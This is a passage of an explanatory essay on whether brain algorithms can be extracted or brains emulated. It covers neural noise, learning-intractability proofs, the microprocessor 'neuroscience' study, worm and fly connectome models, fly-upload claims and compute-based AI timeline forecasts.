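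These tests show the level of detail needed for one output at a time. A rhythm in a lobster's stomach is much simpler than a conversation, and a detail that makes no difference for a second may matter over a month. A model of spikes that leaves out the chemistry of synapses can predict the next few spikes well, but it cannot learn, because learning changes that chemistry. Researchers can find the right level by experiment, but they may need a different one for each ability. They cannot know beforehand how many experiments this will take, which weakens the schedule premise more than separability.

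### How noise limits the precision a copy needs

Nerve cells respond slightly differently each time they receive the same input. Channels in their membranes open and close at random, and synapses often fail to pass on a signal. *The brain-computer analogy* (2023), a review of a collection of papers on this dispute, describes this noise as one of the main differences between brains and computers and says it makes brains less reliable. The noise helps anyone trying to copy a brain, because the copy doesn't need to be more precise than the original.

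Suppose that a cell's voltage fluctuates at random with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, and that a computer records it to the nearest tenth of a millivolt. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of 0.1/√12, or about 0.03 millivolts. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the total is

√(1² + 0.03²) ≈ 1.0004.

To cover a range of 100 millivolts in steps of 0.1 millivolts, the computer needs a thousand levels, which ten bits can represent. Its copy of the cell's voltage is 0.04 per cent noisier than the original.

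Noise also answers the worry that a continuous brain might use infinitely fine differences that no digital machine can store. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that some networks with infinitely precise weights could compute functions that no Turing machine can. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that ordinary kinds of noise remove this advantage, leaving such networks no more powerful than a machine with a finite number of states.

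Some errors matter even though the brain is noisy. If a simulation makes each synapse slightly too strong, the errors add up, whereas random errors partly cancel. We can use the noise level to decide how precisely to record each quantity, but not which quantities to record, so Bell's problem remains.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

Engineers could avoid the problem of detail by training a program on examples of what people do instead of copying the brain. Today's language models begin roughly this way, and Kurzweil now emphasises this method. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that this method cannot work. Unlike Penrose, they accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists, but they claim that nobody can find it by learning from data in a realistic time.

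Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> takes about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need over 30 trillion years to finish.

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A situation is a string of up to *n* binary digits. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If half of the possible behaviours in each situation are human-like, a program that chooses one 51 per cent of the time is good enough. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, present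 or future, and she only has to succeed some of the time.

Van Rooij's team then show that if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, someone could use it to solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, one receives example inputs with yes-or-no answers and must tell whether a short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. One could run Dr. Ingenia's method on the examples several times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and answer "perfect" if any of them beats chance. But in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given a standard assumption that most computer scientists accept. If that assumption holds, Dr. Ingenia cannot have an efficient method.

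From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They also reject building a human-like system piece by piece, because if engineers could efficiently model each ability and then combine the models, they would have an efficient method for the whole, which the paper argues is impossible.

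Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The examples come from human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer could efficiently sample. The theorem therefore shows that no method learns efficiently from every such source, which computer scientists already broadly knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is a source from which no method can learn efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players nearly always choose legal moves.

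He showed the gap by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The mathematics is the same if the examples are photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories, so the proof would make learning to classify those photographs intractable. But a neural network learned to classify them well in 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of sorting images by whether they are darker or lighter than a medium grey.

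Other results of this kind have not stopped engineers either. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network of three threshold units. Deciding whether some choice of weights makes the network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. The theorem concerns the worst cases, and engineers can train networks with billions of weights because the cases they meet are easier or because they accept an imperfect answer. But the paper also points out that even when suitable weights exist, there is no guarantee that anyone will find them.

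A defender of the theorem might try to repair it by arguing that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm. The record of what people do would then have to include the results of algorithms that are impossible to learn from examples, such as those that encrypt messages. Guerzhoy replies that people need paper for such work, and that the data would also include the steps they write down, which could make learning much easier. He also doubts that failing to predict encrypted output is an interesting way to fall short of a human being, since other people can't predict it either.

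He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. A learning method works when its built-in assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases, suit the data, as the network's did for photographs. Nobody has proved whether engineers can find biases that suit all of human behaviour. Children learn to behave like people, starting with whatever their genes provide, so at least one combination of biases and experience works. The theorem is therefore no evidence against a forecast based on training, though the lack of a proof doesn't support such a forecast either. Even a repaired theorem would cover only learning from behaviour. It wouldn't apply to Kurzweil's original plan of examining brains, because recordings and wiring diagrams contain information that examples of behaviour leave out.

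### Abilities and consciousness

Several recent arguments hold that thinking depends on living material. Johannes Jaeger, one of the biologists behind the engine-block argument, contends in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, which algorithms do not. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026), he discussed what he calls the cyborg myth, the idea that people could seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. He also argued that organisms can judge which problems are worth solving and that AI cannot.

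Cochlear implants and the lobster's electronic neuron show that a machine part can take over a particular job in a nervous system. Jaeger can reply that neither part grows or repairs itself, so a body made entirely of such parts would no longer be alive in his sense. That may be true, but it would limit what the body could do only if some ability requires self-repair. Jaeger, Roli and Kauffman considered the objection that no experiment may be able to distinguish a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent. They answered that their account of agency explains more, but they did not name a task that the algorithm would fail.

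Arguments that living material matters are more often about consciousness. The British neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, partly because what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of as cleanly as software can from hardware. He also distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, so a machine could become more intelligent without becoming conscious. If Seth is right, a computer might write, plan and catch fly balls as well as a person without feeling anything.

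Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru made a similar case soon afterwards. They argued that the brain mixes discrete spikes with continuous chemistry and electric fields, that its processes at different scales cannot be separated, and that its need to save energy shapes how it computes. They see this as a reason to doubt that today's digital machines could be conscious, but leave open whether some other artificial material could be. Their claim about scales is close to Bell's. Researchers could test whether it holds for abilities as Szücs's team did with the lobster, by leaving out the smaller scales and seeing what the circuit can no longer do.

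## Whether a brain's algorithms can be found by examining it

Even if the brain follows procedures that a computer could follow too, somebody still has to find out what they are. Kurzweil's plan in 2005 was to find them by scanning brains. Nobody can check in advance whether this will work on a human brain, because nobody knows the right answer to compare the results with. But researchers can try the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand completely.

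### A chip examined as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. From this they wrote a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation gave them about 1.5 gigabytes of complete, noise-free data a second.

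Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. Each transistor belongs to a small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and the games use those circuits in different ways. A researcher who had only the test results might wrongly conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

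They also treated each transistor's switching on as a spike, and plotted how often it happened against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as a cell in a monkey's visual cortex responds to a direction of motion. But none of the five whose curves they published is directly involved in setting the brightness. The responses probably arose because the picture and the chip's work both change from one stage of a game to the next. In the monkeys, applying a current to the cells showed that the correspondence mattered to the animal. The lesions on the chip were less helpful, because they correctly showed that a game depended on a transistor but not what the transistor did.

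To study the chip's wiring, Jonas and Kording used a program from *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015) that sorts neurons into types by how they connect. In the part of the chip that holds three of its registers, or small memory stores, the program found several types of transistor. One type holds a digital value in time with the chip's clock, and others mostly turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The types do differ in how their transistors connect, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Sorting the transistors this way also doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

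Some analyses came closer. One statistical method estimates whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but for Pitfall it didn't detect the reverse effect. Another method, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns, produced patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these only because they already knew what 25 of the chip's signals were for.

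The chip differs from a brain in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, and a transistor has far fewer inputs than a neuron. But several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has only one kind of component, behaves the same way every time and lets the experimenter change anything. A stronger objection is that the experiments didn't isolate single operations. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, but even that uses many different operations at once. Neuroscientists try to find tasks that involve only one, although they rarely succeed. Jonas and Kording think they might have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated a single piece of arithmetic. They also started without a theory, and grant that someone who guessed the right structure could test the guess fairly easily.

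Another difference favours the brain. The console reads the rules of Donkey Kong from a cartridge, so even a perfect account of the chip's 3,510 transistors would not include those rules. A brain has no cartridge, so whatever it has learned must be somewhere in the tissue, although a map of connections that leaves out their strengths might still miss it.

The experiment shows that researchers can examine a computer in great detail without discovering its procedures, which counts against the discoverability premise. But it also weakens one of the critics' arguments. Epstein predicts that neuroscientists will never find a representation in the brain, and Brette notes that nobody has convincingly identified the brain's elementary operations. The same kinds of analysis failed to reveal the operations of a chip that certainly has some, so failing to find them in the brain is weak evidence that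 they don't exist.

The Visual6502 team also simulated the chip, which didn't require understanding how it computes. Their simulation runs the games although it contains only transistors and wires, with nothing labelled as an adder or a register. It works because the team knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, and every transistor on the chip responds the same way. Whole brain emulation would apply the same method to neurons. The obvious animal to try it on is the roundworm C. elegans, whose wiring researchers have known for decades.

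### What the worm's wiring leaves out

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only 302 neurons, and biologists can identify the same ones in every worm. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge published its connectome, the map of how the neurons connect, which they traced in electron microscope images of thin slices. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), much of the cord that runs along the worm's belly was missing from the map, and researchers who tried to fill it in assumed without good reason that some neurons were typical of others. Later work filled many of the map's gaps, and it is still the most thoroughly studied connectome of any animal.

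If the wiring were enough, researchers could use it to calculate what happens when one neuron becomes active. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They altered worms so that a focused flash of light would activate a single neuron and every neuron would glow more brightly when active. They activated the neurons of the head one at a time in 113 worms and watched the others for 30 seconds. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

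Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons connected only indirectly. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly even though, based on the wiring, they should have barely responded.

A signal can travel by many routes, so for a fairer comparison Randi and colleagues built a computer model of the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and its sign from the genes active in the cells. They scored the model's predictions with *R*², on which a perfect prediction gets 1 and guessing the average response for every pair gets 0. The model scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average. When they fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

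One reason is that a map of connections doesn't always show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbour. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY with another. If it is unknown whether each of ten connections excites or inhibits, the same map fits 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits. Experience and the worm's current state also change how strongly neurons affect each other, and the responses of most pairs varied from trial to trial.

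Neurons also communicate without synapses. Many release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi's team repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release, and the wiring matched their responses better, though still poorly. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections. In normal worms it strongly affected three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond, but in the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) gives a draft map of these signals, based on which cells make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it.

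The measurements also have weaknesses. The worms couldn't move freely during the recordings, and the altered strain was sluggish even when free, crawling at no more than a fifth of the normal speed. Activating one neuron at a time doesn't show how several act together. Some of the disagreement may come from the model's assumptions about timing rather than the wiring. But the findings about RID's effects and about directly connected pairs with no effect don't depend on any model.

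Randi's team had measured how signals spread by activating neurons and watching the responses. They then used these measurements to predict which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms, and their predictions were better than any based on the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only a core set of the neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. It compares the model with the 2023 measurements by activating each model neuron in turn. Nearly forty years after the wiring map, researchers can model parts of the worm, but they cannot calculate from the map alone how strongly one neuron will respond to another.

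### How a fruit fly adds vectors

The best evidence that researchers can find a brain's procedures comes from a larger nervous system, the fruit fly's. A fly's heading is the direction its head points, which differs from its travelling direction when wind blows it sideways or it walks backwards. The fly needs its travelling direction to keep track of where it has been.

Earlier researchers had found the fly's compass, a ring of 46 cells called EPG cells. At any moment the cells in one part of the ring are the most active, and this bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. In January 2022 two teams reported in the same issue of *Nature* how the fly works out its travelling direction from its heading. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon worked mainly with flying flies (*Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*), and Lu, Behbahani and colleagues studied walking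 ones (*Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*).

The method uses vectors, which are quantities with a length and a direction, such as a speed and a heading. A row of cells that each stand for one direction from 0° to 360° can represent a vector with a wave of activity. The height of the wave is the vector's length, and the position of its peak is the vector's direction. Suppose one group of cells carries a wave of height 3 that peaks at 0°, another carries a wave of height 4 that peaks at 90°, and a third group adds up what it receives from the other two.

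| Direction the cell stands for | 0° | 53° | 90° | 143° | 180° | 233° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of height 3 at 0° | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | −2.4 | −3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Wave of height 4 at 90° | 0 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | −3.2 | −4 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −4 |

The sum is another wave of the same shape, with height 5 and a peak at about 53°. Someone who walks 3 kilometres north and then 4 kilometres east also ends up 5 kilometres from the start, at 53° east of north. This works for any two waves of this kind because

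3 cos *θ* + 4 cos(*θ* − 90°) = 3 cos *θ* + 4 sin *θ* = 5 cos(*θ* − 53°).

The height is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the angle is the one whose tangent is 4/3. Each cell only adds two numbers, without working out a square root or a tangent, and the answer appears as the position and height of the new wave. Cells can't fire a negative number of times, but if each wave sits on top of a steady level of firing, the peak of the sum stays in the same place.

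The fly adds four such waves, each from a group of cells that represents movement in one diagonal direction relative to the head: forward-left, forward-right, backward-left or backward-right. Two groups would be enough if each could represent movement in both directions along its diagonal. But according to *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* (2023), these cells can pass on a signal only when they are excited, so each diagonal needs a second group for the opposite direction.

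Each group receives a copy of the compass bump, and its wave gets taller the faster the fly moves in that group's direction. The forward groups' fibres are offset to either side by one-eighth of the width of a structure called the fan-shaped body, which shifts their waves by 45°. The backward groups' fibres have the same offset but connect to the input ends of the next cells, called hΔB cells. Each hΔB cell's output end is half the structure's width away, which adds 180°, so the backward waves end up at 135° to either side.

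For example, suppose a fly faces north while the wind pushes it east at a speed of 1. Its movement has components of 0.71 forward-right and 0.71 backward-right, and none towards the left. These two vectors point north-east and south-east, and add up to a vector of length 1 pointing east. If the fly turns to face east and the wind again pushes it to its right, every wave shifts by 90° with the compass, and the sum points south. In this way, signals about movement relative to the body become a direction in the world.

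### The evidence that flies use this method

Lyu's team fixed flies in place, showed them moving dots that simulated flight in six directions, and recorded the activity of the compass and the hΔB cells. The hΔB bump was offset from the compass bump by the same angle as the simulated direction. The two bumps lined up when the fly seemed to fly forwards and were opposite when it seemed to fly backwards. The team then measured the height of each of the four waves, shifted the waves by 45° and 135°, and added them. The result closely matched the measured position of the hΔB bump. The team adjusted no numbers to get this match, but they assumed that all four groups contribute equally. The prediction was also good when they instead weighted the groups by synapse counts from a fly connectome.

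They also interfered with the groups, which is a stricter test, while recording from cells that receive much of their input from hΔB cells. When they blocked the output of the compass, the bump remained but no longer tracked the outside world. Weakening the backward groups brought the bump into closer alignment with the heading. Exciting the backward groups, or silencing the forward ones, turned the bump by about 180°. Each change to the fly's circuit produced the mistake that the vector sum predicts, much as children's subtraction mistakes reveal the procedure they are using.

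Lu and colleagues built a model with the same number of cells of each type as the connectome: 40 forward cells, 20 backward cells and 19 hΔB cells. They based the connection strengths on synapse counts. In the model, the hΔB bump followed the direction of travel whichever way the fly faced. It no longer did this properly if they removed the shift in the wiring or left out either the forward or backward cells. To check this in real flies, they showed walking flies a dark shape that seemed to rush towards them. The flies backed away, and in 28 such retreats the hΔB bump jumped by about half a turn, while the compass bump stayed in place.

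They also tested whether the circuit matters for behaviour. In the dark, a fly that has found food walks back and forth over that spot. When the researchers suppressed the forward cells, the flies still searched, but often in the wrong place.

The case isn't complete. Many of the altered flies flew badly, and Lyu's team had to leave out about 70 per cent of them in most of the interference experiments. The height of the hΔB bump increases with speed less evenly than a perfect vector's would. The two teams found the same procedure, but they disagree about exactly how the cells carry it out. Lyu's team assumed that a synapse near a cell's output end has more effect than one at its input end, but Lu's model worked better when it treated them equally.

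The findings also bear on the arguments about representation. In Lyu's experiment the bump indicated a direction of travel although the flies were not going anywhere, so it can be wrong. When the researchers changed the activity that feeds the bump, it changed as predicted. Van Gelder could point out that nothing in the circuit happens in separate steps, since all four waves change continuously and at the same time. But the operations are definite: multiply the heading wave by a speed, shift it, and add the results. An engineer could program a robot to carry them out, as with the governor's law.

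### Why this circuit was easier than the chip

Lyu and Lu succeeded partly because they had a theory to test. Theorists had proposed in the early 1990s that neurons might add vectors by adding waves, and a 2017 model of the bee brain had used a similar arrangement. Lyu and Lu also knew what quantity to look for, and the anatomy gave them a clue, because adjacent cells represent neighbouring directions. Working with flies helped too, because geneticists can breed them so that a single type of cell glows or responds to light, which lets experimenters record from that type or switch it on and off. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, had all the data they could want about their chip but no hypothesis about its structure.

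The known circuit, made up of the compass, the four groups and the hΔB cells, has 125 neurons, about a thousandth of those in the fly's brain. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has since described a neighbouring circuit that compares the fly's heading with the direction it wants to go and produces a signal to turn. This comparison is close to the subtraction that Gallistel said an insect's brain must perform when the insect steers by the sun.

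Where experiments have not yet decided between theories, the wiring has often been consistent with several of them. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) mapped the whole region that contains these circuits and found that it could in principle compute arbitrary vectors. But to explain how the fly remembers its way home, the paper still had to consider models that store the route as one vector and models that store it as two separate components. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) notes that researchers still disagree about whether insects have anything like a map in their heads.

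### Models built from the fly's connectome

In 2024 a large consortium published a connectome of an adult fly's whole brain, and other researchers used such maps to build working models. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain with threshold units that also slowly lose charge. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits on the chemical that the neuron appears to release. They gave every neuron the same properties and fitted one number to the data, which was the effect of a single synapse.

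They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons trigger the motor cells involved in feeding, and the researchers confirmed predictions by activating neurons in living flies. Futurism gives the model's accuracy as 95 per cent, but the test was mostly whether a neuron takes part in a short path from sensing to movement, not how strongly it responds. The worm model had to predict the size of the response for thousands of pairs of neurons, most connected only indirectly. The fly model also leaves out neuropeptides and learning, and its neurons are silent until someone activates them.

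The same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a different method. They built a network from the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, but left several hundred properties of the cells and synapses unknown. They then trained the network to detect motion in videos, using the kind of method that trains AI systems. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which had been used in training. So wiring can be enough to predict what individual cell types do if researchers also know the task. Decades of experiments had shown that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, but researchers can't state the task that precisely for most of a human brain.

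This result supports Gauthier and colleagues' suggestion that researchers begin with the task an animal solves, but not the idea that a scan alone reveals a procedure.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, including Shiu) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the person's style well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the person would recall the memory or report that it had none.

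In early March 2026, Alexander Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly, and the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the virtual fly's brain model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and it controls a body in a physics simulation. The company says its virtual fly produces several kinds of behaviour.

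Within days the company was more cautious. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress" and explains that it builds on the published connectome and on Lappalainen's kind of model. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that the company combined existing models of the brain and body, apparently without the nerve cord. In a real fly, the nerve cord turns signals from the brain into leg movements. If the model has no nerve cord, the engineers must supply that step some other way, so a lifelike walk is little evidence that the brain model is right. In 2025 two teams released wiring diagrams that join a fly's brain to its nerve cord, so later versions may be able to include it.

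Some of the critics want brain emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who leads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised the company, said he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him calling this his "most important (unheeded) advice". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Experimenters used living flies to check predictions from the taste model underlying the virtual fly, but nobody has published a comparable test of the whole virtual fly. It is therefore a demonstration and not yet evidence that the model reproduces what happens inside a fly.

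Eon has announced only a goal for the mouse. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, it wants to build a full digital emulation of a mouse brain within two years. Other groups have modelled parts of a mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses, along with recordings of tens of thousands of the cells in that volume while the mouse watched videos. A neural network trained on such recordings predicted how cells would respond to new videos. But it learned the relation between video and response from the recordings, so it is a simulation by Zanichelli's definition. Later that year another team simulated a whole mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which showed that a computer can handle a model of this size. The team had to estimate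 most of the connections from general statistics, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse.

Mapping a brain's wiring is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of tracing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Recording neurons' activity has also improved, but no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of larger brains long before matching recordings, and they consider working out what neurons do from how they connect an unsolved problem. They recommend starting with the worm, the young zebrafish and the fly, and measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same individuals to find out which details a working model needs.

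## What each kind of forecast loses if the critics are right

Eon Systems hopes to copy a mouse's brain, while Kurzweil hoped to learn the brain's methods and build a machine that uses them. Either project could succeed without the other. Forecasts about brains and thinking machines come in four kinds, which depend on different assumptions about the brain, so an argument can refute one kind without affecting another.

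### Four kinds of forecast

An extraction forecast, such as Kurzweil's in 2005, says that researchers will find the brain's methods and that engineers will rebuild them in machines.

A copying forecast says that engineers will scan a particular person's brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The philosophy paper *Everything and More* describes the goal as a software model that works the same way as the original brain and so, in theory, has all its psychological features. The usual reference is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought that engineers could reach this goal by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could tell how far away success was in artificial intelligence. Epstein names the neuroscientist Randal Koene, Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Hawking as people who expect to download minds.

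A computing-power forecast uses the brain only as a benchmark. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, of the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many calculations a second a computer would need to match the brain's performance. One of his methods assumes that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 calculations to handle each spike, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second. After comparing several methods, he judged that 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

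His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures to forecast when somebody could afford to train a machine with human abilities. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second for 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in total. Her largest estimate of the calculations needed, about 10<sup>41</sup>, covers all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. In 2020 her median date for AI that would transform the economy was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

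A trend forecast extrapolates from AI systems themselves. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used three measures to estimate when AI will fully automate coding: how much AI speeds up the work (its "uplift"), how much revenue it earns, and its time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The group made a forecast from each measure and combined the results. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives uplift the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level uplift would reach once coding is fully automated.

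| Forecast | Procedure | Separability | Discoverability | What the schedule rests on | Critics' arguments that count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Needs it, but laws would do instead | Needs it | Needs it for whole abilities | Growth of data about brains | Recordings and maps don't reveal methods, and the body is part of the method |
| Copying | Needs it only for the parts it copies, such as synapses | Needs it for those parts | Needs it for those parts | Cost of scanning and computing | A snapshot leaves things out, and every brain is unique |
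| Computing power | Doesn't need it | Needs only some machine to match the brain | Doesn't need it | Price of computing | The estimate leaves out chemistry and electric fields |
| Trend | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it | Growth in what AI systems do | No algorithm, or no trained one, can match people |

Extraction forecasts depend on the strongest assumptions about the brain. A law like the governor's would be as useful to an engineer as a procedure, but the engineer would still have to find it by studying brains, and it would have to work in another material.

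Copying a brain would not require explaining how it recognises a face. According to Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009), a blog with a reader's notes on the roadmap, it would require a firm grasp of the low-level processes and only enough knowledge of the higher ones to check the result. The notes also list the assumptions that scientists will understand the chosen parts well enough to simulate them and that some computer can run the simulation. The experiments on the worm show that scientists do not yet understand the parts that well.

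Whether the brain computes hardly matters for a computing-power forecast. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower even though horses and engines work differently, and Carlsmith asks how much computing would match a brain's performance, whatever the brain is doing. A critic can still argue that he has left out something important, such as neuropeptides or electric fields, which would raise the figure. By Kurzweil's numbers, the price of computing fell by a factor of 2.8 billion in 47 years, halving about every 18 months. At that rate, a figure a thousand times higher would delay the forecast by about 15 years, or longer if prices now fall more slowly. A thousandfold increase is also small compared with the range of Cotra's estimates, which differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>.

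The larger weakness of these forecasts is software. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train GPT-4, twenty times the figure for a 30-year life, but GPT-4 still fell well short of an adult in many ways.

A critic who wants to attack a trend forecast needs an argument about machines. Penrose, Roli's team and van Rooij's team all offered one, but none showed that machines cannot match people. Trends can also stop for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or chips.

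### Epstein's uniqueness problem

Epstein's main arguments against copying minds are the uniqueness problem and the claim that a snapshot of a brain would be meaningless. The first rests on his view that experience changes the brain without leaving a copy of anything in it, and that each change builds on a structure a lifetime of other experiences has already shaped. He concludes that if two people hear Beethoven's Fifth at the same concert, their brains will almost certainly change in completely different ways. He finds this uniqueness inspiring, but also depressing because it makes the neuroscientist's task "daunting almost beyond imagination".

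He may well be right about the concert, but the same rule can produce different changes. Suppose three threshold units each have two inputs and a threshold of 1.5. Whenever a unit should have fired but didn't, it adds 0.5 to the weight of each input that was on. The units start with different weights because their pasts differ. They now have the same experience, in which both inputs come on and the unit should fire.

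| | Starting weights | Total | Fires? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | No | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 | Yes | 1 and 1 |

Unit 1 will fire next time, unit 2 needs another lesson, and unit 3 has learned nothing. An engineer has to measure unit 1's weights to copy it, but to build a fourth unit that learns the same way, she needs only the rule, which all three share.

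In fruit flies, for example, the part of the compass ring that is active when a fly faces north differs from one fly to the next, so nobody can read one fly's heading with a key made for another. Yet the two teams that studied travelling direction found the same vector method in all their flies.

So uniqueness matters mainly for copying, which it makes more expensive. At the $100 a neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues report for young zebrafish, tracing the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and tracing the next person's would cost the same. But uniqueness doesn't make copying impossible, and it is also the reason anyone would want a copy. If all brains were alike, one map would describe everyone's.

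The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman objected in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that each brain also changes constantly and never produces the same set of signals twice in response to the same input. That is a problem for anyone who wants an exact copy. But if he is right, a copy only has to resemble the original about as closely as the original resembles itself from one occasion to the next.

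Each brain is unique, which makes it somewhat harder to extract the rule that brains share. Researchers have to compare many brains to separate that rule from what each individual has learned, and they can't match neurons between two people as they can between two worms.

### Whether a snapshot of a brain would mean anything

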